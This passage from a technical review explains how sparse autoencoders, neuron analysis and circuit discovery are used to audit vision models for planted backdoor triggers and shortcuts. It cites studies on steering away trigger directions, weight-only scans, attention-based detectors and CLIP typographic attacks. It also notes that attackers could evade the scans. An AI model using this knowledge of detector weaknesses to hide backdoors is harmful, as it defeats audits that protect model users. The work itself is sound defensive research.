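A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the standard form, in which an encoder computes the strengths and a decoder rebuilds the activation:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

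ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_j$ of one dictionary feature, and $f_j(x)$ is that feature's strength. In the example above, with no constants, the encoder rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) turn (2.6, 0.8) into the strengths 2 and 1. Each row differs from its feature's direction because it must cancel the other feature's contribution.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

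$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an *L1 penalty* on the total strength, weighted by $\lambda$. The directions normally have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without making the strengths sparser.

The L1 penalty also makes strengths too small. For a single feature with true strength $a$, the loss is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, three features on perpendicular directions with strengths 2, 1 and 0.1 come out at 1.9, 0.9 and 0. A *top-k* rule avoids this by keeping the $k$ largest strengths and setting the others to zero. With $k = 2$, the result is 2, 1 and 0. However, the limit of $k$ features is the same for a patch of blank sky as for a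 patch of crowded street, while the number can vary under the L1 penalty.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch, so some images can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka SAEs learn small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

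### Non-negative matrix factorisation

*Non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF) is an older way to learn a dictionary. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, apply it to one class at a time. They collect the images that the network assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong, and cut them into crops. The crops' activations form a matrix $A$ with one row per crop, which NMF approximates by a product of two smaller matrices:

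$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U W^{\mathsf T}\rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $W$ are the directions, and each row of $U$ holds the strengths for one crop. Since neither matrix can have negative entries, features can only add to one another, which tends to leave many strengths at or near zero. For a new image, the method keeps $W$ fixed and solves for the strengths.

For the class "chain saw", this gave features that looked like the engine and the blade, but also human heads, jeans and vegetation. In another case, a ResNet50 labelled an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential features seemed to represent dirt and ski pants, which people often wear while shovelling snow. An auditor looking for shortcuts would want to see features like these.

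NMF in this form needs activations without negative values. A ResNet's activations after a ReLU meet this condition, but a vision transformer's residual stream does not. Even when the condition is met, NMF may not find the right features. In the fur and wheels example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would satisfy NMF perfectly.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) treats NMF and SAEs as solving the same problem under different constraints. K-means clustering also solves this problem, but allows each activation only one feature. On four large vision models, SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately than two variants of NMF at the same sparsity. SAEs also train on small batches, which makes them practical for hundreds of millions of tokens.

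### Choosing the layer, tokens, images and size

A dictionary describes one layer, so an auditor must choose a layer and which of its vectors to reconstruct. Patch tokens show where in the picture a feature is active. The CLS token has no location but determines the final scores. Some researchers use only the final image embedding, a single vector for the whole picture.

An SAE can't learn a feature that none of its training images contains, so whether a rare trigger gets its own feature depends partly on which images are used. Dictionary size varies widely. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) used 64 features for each of the 768 numbers in a token. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) used four or eight per number.

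| Study | Vision model | Vectors rebuilt | Training images | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | CLIP | All tokens, at every layer | ImageNet; separate SAEs for CelebA and Waterbirds | 49,152 |
| Stevens and colleagues | CLIP and DINOv2 | Patch tokens at one layer | ImageNet | 24,576 |
| Li | DINOv2 and SigLIP | All tokens at layer 6 or 11 | 4,000 everyday photographs | 3,072 or 6,144 |
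| Klotz and colleagues | CLIP and DINOv2 | One embedding per image | Bird photographs or everyday scenes | 128 to 4,096 |

DINOv2 learns from images without captions. SigLIP, like CLIP, learns from images paired with text.

### Naming a feature

Training produces numbered directions without names. To name a feature, an auditor looks at the images that activate it most strongly. When features are computed on patch tokens, their activation strengths also form a heatmap over the image, which can show, for example, that a feature responds to the water and not the duck.

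A feature can be active on a few chosen pictures without representing what they have in common. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that was active on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. When they searched DINOv2's dictionary for a match, they found a feature that was also active on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most showed lamps. An auditor who searches for a feature that matches a suspected trigger could likewise choose one that represents something else.

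CLIP also lets researchers name features with text, because it places images and words in the same space. Joseph and colleagues compared image vectors with the vectors for 5,000 words, then raised one feature at a time to see which words became more probable. Raising one feature moved nearly all the probability to "dragon". The method works only for concepts in the word list, and there may be no word for an arbitrary trigger pattern.

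If people have already labelled the images, an auditor can check which features are active when a label applies. Klotz and colleagues did this for bird attributes such as breast pattern. They matched each attribute with up to three features, because a dictionary may represent "striped belly" with one feature for stripes and another for bellies.

### Testing a feature

A name based on images shows only a correlation. To find out whether the network uses the feature, an auditor changes its strength and runs the remaining layers. The procedure of Stevens and colleagues adds the SAE's reconstruction error back after the change, so that nothing else in the activation moves. For one feature, it reduces to

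$$x' = x + \big(s - f_j(x)\big)\,d_j$$

where $s$ is the new strength. Setting $s = 0$ is *ablation*, and setting it to other values is *steering*. In the two-neuron example, ablating the wheels turns (2.6, 0.8) into (2, 0) and leaves the fur as it was. Setting the first neuron to zero would remove all the fur and part of the wheels.

Stevens and colleagues used this method to suppress "sand" or "grass" in a network that labels the parts of a scene, without changing the labels on the rest of the scene. They also changed which bird species a network predicted by altering features for the bird's markings.

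Klotz and colleagues test features by editing images. An image generator changes one attribute of a bird, such as its breast from plain to spotted, while keeping the same bird, pose and background. The features matched to "spotted" should then switch on, and those matched to "plain" should switch off. Dictionaries from untrained SAEs scored near zero on this test.

Such controls are necessary because an explanation can be convincing even if it reflects nothing the network has learned. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that SAEs, heatmaps and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Klotz and colleagues similarly found that trained SAEs, untrained SAEs and random numbers all scored about the same on a popular measure of whether a feature responds to similar images.

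### Sparsity and steerability in CLIP

Joseph and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, covering every layer of a base-size CLIP transformer. They found that 300 to 700 of the dictionary's 49,152 features were active on a typical patch token. That is about 1% of the dictionary, but 3 to 14 times the number they report for the language model GPT-2. It is also close to the 768 numbers in the original token, so reading a patch's full list of active features would hardly be easier than reading the activation itself. Patches near the centre of the picture had more active features. The CLS token had few active features in early layers and many more from about layer 6 or 7.

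These counts depend on the SAE as well as on CLIP. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026), a top-k dictionary for local parts of the image explained 91% of the variance in CLIP's activations with 12 active features. An auditor can therefore get a much shorter list of active features by accepting a larger reconstruction error.

To measure *steerability*, Joseph and colleagues set a feature to a high strength on every patch and recorded the change in CLIP's probabilities for the 5,000 words:

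$$S_f = \sum_{v}\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\big(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2$$

Here $P_i(v)$ and $\tilde{P}_i(v)$ are the probabilities of word $v$ for image $i$ before and after the change. The score is close to 1 if nearly all the probability moves to one previously unlikely word, and about 0.1 if it spreads evenly over ten such words. The threshold for calling a feature steerable was 0.1. In the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of features passed. At layer 11, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features passed, and about 100 of these moved nearly all the probability to one word.

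A feature with a low score may still matter to an audit, because it may need other features to have an effect or may stand for something missing from the word list. A feature with more than one meaning can also score highly, because the formula ignores whether the favoured words are related.

Joseph and colleagues also compared features with the neurons of the residual stream. In a sample of a quarter of each, the features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words and the neurons about 50. Similar shares of both were steerable, so the dictionary's advantage came from having 64 times as many features as the stream has neurons. Joseph and colleagues then used selected features to reduce CLIP's reliance on backgrounds, hair colour and written words.

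### Differences between vision models

CLIP may not be representative of other vision models. *ViSAEBench* (Gohil, Sheng and Feng, 2026) trained 60 SAEs on ImageNet activations from five base-size vision transformers, which had been trained by four different methods, and scored the dictionaries on seven measures. The choice of transformer explained over 90% of the variance on three measures and over 60% on five. The SAE's own settings mattered most for only one measure, reconstruction error.

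The models differed most clearly in whether their features were active on coherent regions of the image. Features from a Masked Autoencoder, a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images, showed no more spatial structure than expected by chance, while those from the other four transformers were strongly structured. An auditor who expects a patch trigger to appear as a compact spot on a feature's heatmap therefore needs to check that the network's ordinary features produce such spots.

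Reconstruction error was also a poor guide to a dictionary's usefulness. Across the transformers, it diverged from how well the rebuilt activations preserved performance on later tasks (rank correlation −0.70). Features that responded to more consistent sets of images did not predict better results on fine-grained classification either. Gohil and colleagues conclude that results from a single transformer often reflect the transformer more than the SAE. Their comparison does not include backdoored networks, but it suggests that a search method that works on CLIP needs to be tested again on any other model.

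### Known faults of learned dictionaries

A dictionary never reconstructs activations perfectly. Li's SAEs left between 4.5% and 10.5% of the variance unexplained. An auditor who examines only the dictionary would miss anything in that remainder, which could include something the classifier uses.

Some features also go unused, which mostly wastes space. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) reports 231 features that were never active in a dictionary for SigLIP 2 on ImageNet, and 600 that were active on fewer than one token in ten million. Other SAEs have almost no unused features, such as the CLIP dictionaries in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, where at most 0.4% were unused. The SigLIP 2 dictionary also had 431 features that were active on more than 1% of tokens. Features this common are harder to name from a few top images.

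A more serious problem is that two training runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries. Fel, Lubana and colleagues changed only the random seed, matched the features of the two dictionaries as closely as possible, and averaged the cosine between paired directions. For a top-k SAE on DINOv2, the average was about 0.5, where 1 means identical dictionaries. They describe this, as a first approximation, as half the features surviving and half being new. They then required each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which made the dictionaries about as stable as those from older methods. Li notes, however, that later work traced this stability to the starting point of training and to how it was measured.

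Similar directions do not guarantee similar effects, because two features can point the same way and be active on different patches. Li therefore ablated a feature, separately ablated its partner from another run, and compared the changes in the transformer's final output. A pair passed if

$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta\rVert^2} \le 0.25$$

where $\delta$ is the change from the original feature and $\delta'$ the change from its partner. Only 12% of pairs passed at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with 3,072 features. Doubling that last dictionary to 6,144 features lowered the share to about 41%. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, so the matches that did pass were not accidents.

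Features can also divide up concepts in unhelpful ways. In *feature splitting*, several features share one concept, as with the striped belly. In *feature absorption*, a general feature stays inactive on some cases because a more specific feature covers them. For example, a "bird" feature might not activate on owls. In *feature composition*, one feature represents two concepts that usually occur together. This would be a particular problem when auditing for shortcuts, because waterbirds and water might end up in the same feature.

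Feature splitting does not explain most of Li's failures. When a weighted combination of all the second dictionary's features was allowed to replace the original feature, the number of passing pairs at layer 6 of DINOv2 rose only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560. An auditor therefore can't assume that a feature missing from a dictionary has been split among several others in it.

The evidence on dictionary size is mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports that larger and sparser dictionaries respond to more consistent sets of images, using a benchmark based on a large user study. Klotz and colleagues found that larger dictionaries often matched human labels better but responded less correctly when a single attribute of the image changed. The response to edited images matters more to an auditor because it tests whether a feature tracks the suspected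 cause or only something that accompanies it. Training several dictionaries of moderate size and checking which findings recur is a reasonable precaution, although a real feature may appear in only one run.

### Are neurons already readable?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had abandoned neurons too early. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the InceptionV1 circuit that became a standard example of superposition. He now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. They saw a car feature spread into several dog neurons and took this as a sign that the network was packing unrelated features together, but no later neuron reads that combination back out.

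His main evidence from vision is a set of retrained networks. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in versions with ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as all cars, but these neurons did not mix unrelated things. He estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. He cautions that this number depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single function.

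Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic make a related case for language models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it, which can explain why it is active for seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE features in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

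There is less agreement on how few neurons matter at any moment. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one language model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 models. The largest Gemma 3 model still needed 21.5% of its neurons on each token, which was about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest Gemma 3 model needed.

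These results do not directly contradict the CLIP measurements. The neurons in this debate are mostly hidden units inside the MLP, whereas Joseph and colleagues compared features with individual residual-stream values. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to that stream, so it already supplies a direction much like a dictionary feature's. The evidence for interpretable neurons is also narrower in vision than in language, since the retrained InceptionV1 networks are convolutional and the late layers of the original InceptionV1 remain hard to interpret.

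Readable neurons would spare an auditor several of the problems described above, because neurons need no extra training, do not change with an SAE's random seed and leave no reconstruction error. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of finetuned language models with those of the original models and reported that the comparison helps an auditor find hidden behaviour. The method requires a reference model.

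Most of the evidence also concerns ordinary inputs. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that the original purpose of interpretability was to reveal unexpected behaviour, so the choice of inputs matters. A neuron or dictionary feature that looks like a "bird" detector on every clean image could also respond to a trigger that none of those images contains. Since neurons are available without further training, an auditor might examine them first and train a dictionary when no single neuron explains a suspicious effect. FeatureRE provides some direct support for this order in convolutional networks, since it works by finding a small set of neurons that triggered images share.

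## How a trigger is represented inside a vision transformer and carried to the label

An auditor who finds a suspicious neuron or dictionary feature still has to show how it leads to the wrong label. For a patch trigger in a vision transformer, this means tracing information from the patch's tokens to the CLS token. Most research on this path uses triggers or similar disturbances that the researchers already know.

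### One direction for the trigger

Karayalçin and colleagues tested whether a network represents its trigger as a single direction in the activations. They downloaded backdoored base-size transformers from BackdoorBench, with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The networks classified CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) or Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Since the researchers knew each trigger, they could pair every clean image $x$ with a triggered copy $x_t$. The direction at layer $l$ is the average difference between the two activations over $n$ pairs:

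$$r^l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,\,x_t)} \big(x_t^l - x^l\big)$$

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to each image and leaves what the trigger adds to all of them. One version of the direction covers only the CLS token and has 768 numbers, while the other covers all tokens and has 151,296 for a 224-pixel image.

To test whether the direction affects the label, Karayalçin and colleagues added it to the activations of clean images and subtracted it from those of triggered images. For each network, they report results at the layer where the effect grew most over the previous layer. When they added the all-token version, the networks classified 93.7% of clean images as the target class, compared with 97.7% for images with the real triggers. Subtracting it restored the correct label for 53.8% of triggered images, compared with 2.1% without steering. The CLS version was weaker, at 67.6% for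 adding and 21.3% for subtracting. They did not tune the steering strength or steer at several layers at once, so better results may be possible.

They also removed the direction permanently from the weights. Every attention and MLP block ends with a matrix $W$ that writes into the residual stream, and the layer that turns image patches into tokens writes into it too. They replaced each of these matrices with

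$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r\,r^{\mathsf T} W$$

where $r$ has length 1. For an input $z$, the number $r^{\mathsf T} W z$ measures how far the output $Wz$ points along $r$, and the formula subtracts exactly that part. After the edit, none of these matrices can write anything along $r$.

The results below are averages over the 33 networks whose backdoor originally worked on at least 90% of images. *Recovered accuracy* is the share of triggered images that a network labels correctly.

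| Dataset | Networks | Attack success before | Attack success after | Recovered accuracy after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 84.6% | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 51.4% | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 56.4% | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 64.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% |

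The blended attack on CIFAR-100 was the exception. At a poisoning rate of 5%, its success rate fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%, while every other attack's success rate fell below 5%. Recovered accuracy stayed well below clean accuracy, which Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least partly to the trigger still covering or distorting the image.

Average accuracy also hides that disabling the backdoor impaired recognition of the target class. In one CIFAR-100 network, which had a fixed-patch backdoor called TrojanNN, the edit reduced recognition of images that truly belonged to the target class from 90% to zero. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, because the target class makes up one test image in a hundred. In the network with the warp trigger (WaNet) at the same poisoning rate, recognition of the target class fell from 75% to 14%. This is probably because triggered images already resemble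 the target class in later layers, so the average difference includes features of the class itself.

The earlier example of fur and wheels shows how removing one direction can damage another. Applying the formula to the activation (2.6, 0.8) with the wheels direction (0.6, 0.8) gives (1.28, −0.96). This removes the wheels but also shortens the fur vector by a fifth, because the two directions overlap. Ablating the dictionary feature left the fur unchanged at (2, 0).

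These experiments are good evidence that the direction has a causal role in the backdoor, but they don't show that it represents only the trigger. They also required access to the trigger from the start.

### When the trigger reaches the CLS token

Steering at each layer shows roughly where the trigger information is. With a fixed patch, adding the all-token direction worked best in the earliest layers. There, the direction mostly reflects how the patch changes particular tokens, so adding it is much like pasting the patch into the image. The CLS direction generally had no effect in early layers, but its effect then rose sharply over two or three layers, which suggests that the trigger information had reached the CLS token.

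The layer at which this happened depended on the trigger. The warp, BPP (which reduces the number of colours) and SSBA (which adds a faint pattern that differs from image to image) are subtle triggers, and they reached the CLS token earlier than fixed patches did. For SSBA, the rise began around layer 5 or 6 of 12 on all three datasets. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that these triggers make small changes that the network can detect in each token separately, whereas a fixed patch appears in one place and detecting it depends more on position.

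The area a trigger covers does not explain the difference by itself. The blended attack spreads a faint Hello Kitty picture over the whole image but behaves like the fixed patches. One token may contain part of an ear and another part of the bow, so the network has to detect different things in different places.

The pattern also held for two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S. Steering the CLS token of DeiT-S worked only in the last few layers for a simple patch, but from around the middle of the network for the warp. Swin-S has no CLS token, so the researchers used the average over all its tokens. This timing matters when choosing where to train a dictionary, because one trained on the CLS token in layer 3 would probably miss a patch trigger, even if the patch tokens in the same layer showed it clearly.

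In networks with subtle triggers, some adversarial examples moved activations in nearly the same direction as the trigger, even though they did not contain it. An *adversarial example* is an image with tiny pixel changes, calculated from the network's gradients, that alter its label. Karayalçin and colleagues made such examples from clean images and compared the change in activations with the trigger direction. In the BPP network for CIFAR-100 with 10% poisoning, 41% of the examples were classified as the target class, and the cosine between their activation changes and the trigger direction was about 0.8 in the middle layers. In the WaNet network, only 4% were classified as the target class, but the cosine for those was about 0.7. With a simple patch trigger, 8% were classified as the target class, and the cosine stayed at 0.1 or below until the last layer.

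Tiny changes across an image can apparently imitate a subtle trigger but not a sticker. They might therefore help estimate a subtle trigger's direction without knowledge of the trigger. The experiment does not show this, since Karayalçin and colleagues needed the trigger to calculate the direction they compared against.

### A scan that needs only the weights

The early arrival of subtle triggers suggested a detector that needs no images. The classifier's last layer has one vector $c_i$ for each class $i$, and the class's score depends on how far the CLS token points along $c_i$. Early layers mostly detect colours, edges and similar patterns, so they have little reason to write directly towards one class. A backdoor may create such a connection. For each class, the scan counts the large entries in the product of $c_i$ with the output matrices $W$ of the first few layers:

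$$s_i = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\big[\,|c_i^{\mathsf T} W|_j > t\,\big]$$

Here $j$ runs over all entries in those layers and $t$ is a threshold. The scan then compares the highest score with the next highest:

$$Z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{second}}}{\max\big(\operatorname{std}(\text{all scores except } s_{\text{top}}),\, t\big)}$$

It flags the network if $Z$ is above 3 and identifies the top class as the target. For example, if the top class scores 30, the next scores 6, and the standard deviation of all scores except the top one is 4, then $Z = (30 - 6)/4 = 6$.

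The scan takes about a minute per network. WaNet and BPP were easy to detect, and WaNet's target class stood out for many combinations of threshold and number of layers. SSBA was often borderline, and patch triggers such as TrojanNN showed no clear sign. This fits the timing results, since a patch trigger that reaches the CLS token late is less likely to leave a trace in the early layers.

Karayalçin and colleagues present these results as grids of scores across settings. An auditor with an unknown network would have to choose the settings in advance, and the grids don't give a false-alarm rate for that choice. They acknowledge that an attacker who controls training could avoid the scan fairly easily. The scan is mainly useful because it covers subtle triggers, which attention-based defences often miss.

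### How attention picks up a patch

Patch triggers are easier to see in the attention blocks. Each block in a base-size transformer has 12 parallel *heads*. For every token, a head assigns weights to all the tokens, takes a weighted average of vectors computed from them, and adds a transformed version of the result to the token. A patch in the corner can influence the CLS token when a head gives the corner's tokens a large weight in the CLS token's average.

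*Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) found that heatmaps of a triggered image highlight the trigger, and proposed covering the brightest area as a defence. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the attention heads with one another. On clean images, the heads usually attend to different places. A conspicuous trigger patch can make nearly all of them attend to the same spot, which the method detects using the average cosine between their attention patterns. A blended trigger affects the heads unevenly, so some spread their attention widely while others concentrate it on a few image patches. The method measures this by how much the entropy of the attention pattern varies across heads.

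DetectViT flags an image if either measure is more than three standard deviations above its average on a small set of unrelated clean images. With 128 such images, it caught every triggered image in a test on the BadCLIP attack and falsely flagged 0.17% of clean ones. The three patch attacks in the tests all use optimised patches, and one, BadViT, is designed to attract attention, so an ordinary sticker might be harder to detect.

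A large attention weight shows which part of the image a head draws on, but not what information it copies. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) examined that information with a method that describes each of CLIP's heads in words. The study finetuned one copy of CLIP on clean CIFAR-10 images and another on images poisoned with a small black-and-white patch. Adding the patch to an image changed the descriptions greatly in the backdoored copy but left them largely the same in the clean one. This comparison again used a known trigger, and a changed description does not prove that the head causes the wrong label.

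### Written words as a natural patch trigger

CLIP has a weakness that closely resembles a patch trigger, although nobody planted it. A word written on an image can override what the image shows. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat that CLIP labels as a goose because "Goose" is written across the picture. Researchers call this a *typographic attack*. It is useful for studying the path from a patch to the label because anyone can add words to an image and know exactly where they are.

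In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) located the attention heads that carry a word written in the image to the CLS token. They first trained linear classifiers to predict either the object or the written word from the CLS token at each layer. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network. Accuracy for the word was low in early layers, rose steeply in the second half and exceeded 99% at the end. Attention blocks added information about the word, while MLP blocks tended to reduce it.

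They then pasted words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by the share of its attention from the CLS token to the image that went to the words. A few heads in the second half of the network scored noticeably higher than the rest. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they tested setting each head's contribution to the CLS token to zero, and selected the head if this reduced the effect of the words. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary images had dropped by one percentage point. The selected heads made up at most 10.1% of all heads. Without them, accuracy on ImageNet pictures with misleading words rose by up to 22 points.

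Hufe and colleagues also changed the selected heads' attention directly. The more attention they shifted from the image to the CLS token itself, the less the words affected the label, and shifting it back strengthened the effect. This is stronger causal evidence than the attention scores alone. The result also resembles the late arrival of patch triggers in the networks Karayalçin and colleagues studied, although a word that CLIP has learned to read may take a different path from an arbitrary sticker.

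Liu and colleagues reached a similar result with a separate sparse dictionary for each head. Some heads had features that activated on images with little in common except their text, while others had features for visually similar objects, such as Siamese cats. Suppressing the text heads raised accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1%. The method needs no class labels, but one of its two scores uses images with text inserted at known positions. An auditor would need similar information about a trigger to calculate that score.

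### How circuit discovery works

*Circuit discovery* traces how information moves between heads, which a list of heads does not show. It treats the network as a graph whose nodes are components, such as heads and MLP blocks, and whose edges are the connections between them. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so each later component receives a sum of earlier outputs. An edge represents one term in that sum, so a researcher can change it without changing what the sending component passes to other components.

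*Activation patching* tests an edge by replacing its contribution with the one from another image. It uses pairs of images that differ in the feature under study, such as a photograph of a zebra and the same photograph with the zebra painted out. Call these $x$ and $\tilde x$, and let $g_u$ be the output of component $u$. With a circuit $C$, component $v$ receives

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u}\big[\,i_{uv}\, g_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\, g_u(\tilde x)\,\big]$$

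where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to $C$ and 0 otherwise. Edges in the circuit therefore carry information from the zebra picture, and all others carry what the network computes when the zebra is missing.

The search starts with all edges and removes them one at a time, leaving an edge out if its removal hardly changes the score for "zebra". The remaining circuit is *faithful* if the network performs nearly as well when only its edges carry the original information.

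Patching is slow because it has to test every edge at least once. *Attribution* estimates the same effects from gradients, by multiplying the difference between an edge's two contributions by the rate at which the score changes with the edge's contribution. This is much faster, but it can be inaccurate because a transformer's response is not linear. A common refinement averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs.

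### Edge-based circuits in vision transformers

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) applied edge patching to a base-size vision transformer and to CLIP. They gave all heads in an attention block a single shared input, which reduces the number of edges in a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads from well over 10,000 to 2,041. For each ImageNet class, they used 128 correctly classified images and versions of them with the object painted out.

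On the ordinary transformer, circuits with about 200 edges, fewer than 10% of the total, kept nearly perfect accuracy on their class. The best gradient-based method needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and the simplest one did little better than removing edges at random. Circuits for similar classes also shared more edges, so the circuits for two corgi breeds, for example, overlapped more with each other than with the circuit for revolvers.

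When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for the same class with different images, they found circuits that only partly overlapped. The number of edges shared by two circuits, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, was between 0.6 and 0.8. For circuits of equal size, about 75% to 89% of the edges in one also appear in the other. The researchers suggest that the network contains several partly redundant paths. An auditor who cuts one path could therefore leave another intact.

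They also searched for circuits behind typographic attacks in CLIP, using 13 words that worked well as attacks. They kept information from the image with the word and replaced the rest with information from the same image without it. In each component of the circuit, they found the average direction that the word added and removed that direction whenever it appeared. The table shows the results at a steering strength chosen to cut attack success by about 90%.

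| Position of the words | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% | 1.6% | 57.1% | 55.7% |
| Along the border | 39.5% | 3.1% | 57.1% | 49.9% |

Random circuits of the same size did not have this effect, so general damage to the network is an unlikely explanation. Intervening only in early layers also worked. This is compatible with the late heads that Hufe and colleagues found, because the intervention changed all tokens, including those that contained the word. Blocking the information in those tokens prevents late heads from copying it to the CLS token.

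Żukowska and colleagues' method for building class circuits is less suitable for an audit. They paint out the object and leave the background unchanged, so edges that carry only background information look irrelevant and drop out of the circuit. They did this deliberately, to find how the network recognises the object itself, but the resulting circuit would also omit a shortcut through the background or a trigger in the corner.

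### Circuits built from dictionary features

A circuit of heads and MLP blocks shows where information goes but not what it represents. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, used dictionary features as nodes instead. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and estimated the importance of a connection from feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ as

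$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u_0)$$

Here $m$ is the score for the class compared with the average score of all classes, and $u_0$ is the feature's median activation. The formula multiplies the change in $u$ by the estimated effect of $u$ on $d$ and then by the effect of $d$ on the class. The search selects the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the previous layer that affect them most, and continues back to the first layer.

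On 1,500 ImageNet images, these feature circuits reproduced 94.1% of the ordinary transformer's class score, averaged over circuits of different sizes, while circuits of neurons reproduced 61.4%. The gap was larger for CLIP, where feature circuits reproduced 82.3% and neuron circuits 32.4%. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, and without a correction for this noise, the feature circuits reproduced only 74.2% on the ordinary transformer. As in the CLIP comparison by Joseph and colleagues, the neurons here are residual-stream values, not MLP neurons.

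In one example, features for green led to features for round fruit and then to one for Granny Smith apples. In another, the circuit for "freight car" included a graffiti feature alongside features for containers and wheels. Kim and colleagues removed such unwanted features in seven classes with known shortcuts. The network then became better at telling images of the real class from images with only the misleading cue (AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904), while its overall accuracy barely changed.

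These circuits average each feature over all tokens, which makes them easier to read but removes information about where in the image the feature was active. An auditor tracing a patch would therefore need to go back to the individual tokens.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also averages over image patches. It uses *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP block's output from its input. It weights each connection between two features by the first feature's activation multiplied by its estimated effect on the second, then traces positive connections backwards from the class score. In icons for abstract words, the path to "angry" might run through features for fire and faces. When the icons contained written words, the path ran through features for text instead. A single label can therefore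 have more than one circuit, as one would expect in a network where both real birds and a sticker lead to "bird".

### Tracing a patch trigger to its target class

An auditor can combine these methods to trace a planted patch. Suppose the auditor knows that a yellow square in the bottom-right corner makes a network label trucks as birds. The auditor makes pairs of truck images, one with the square and one without, and measures the "bird" score minus the "truck" score for each image. If the square raises this difference from −4 to 6 on average, the circuit has to account for a change of 10.

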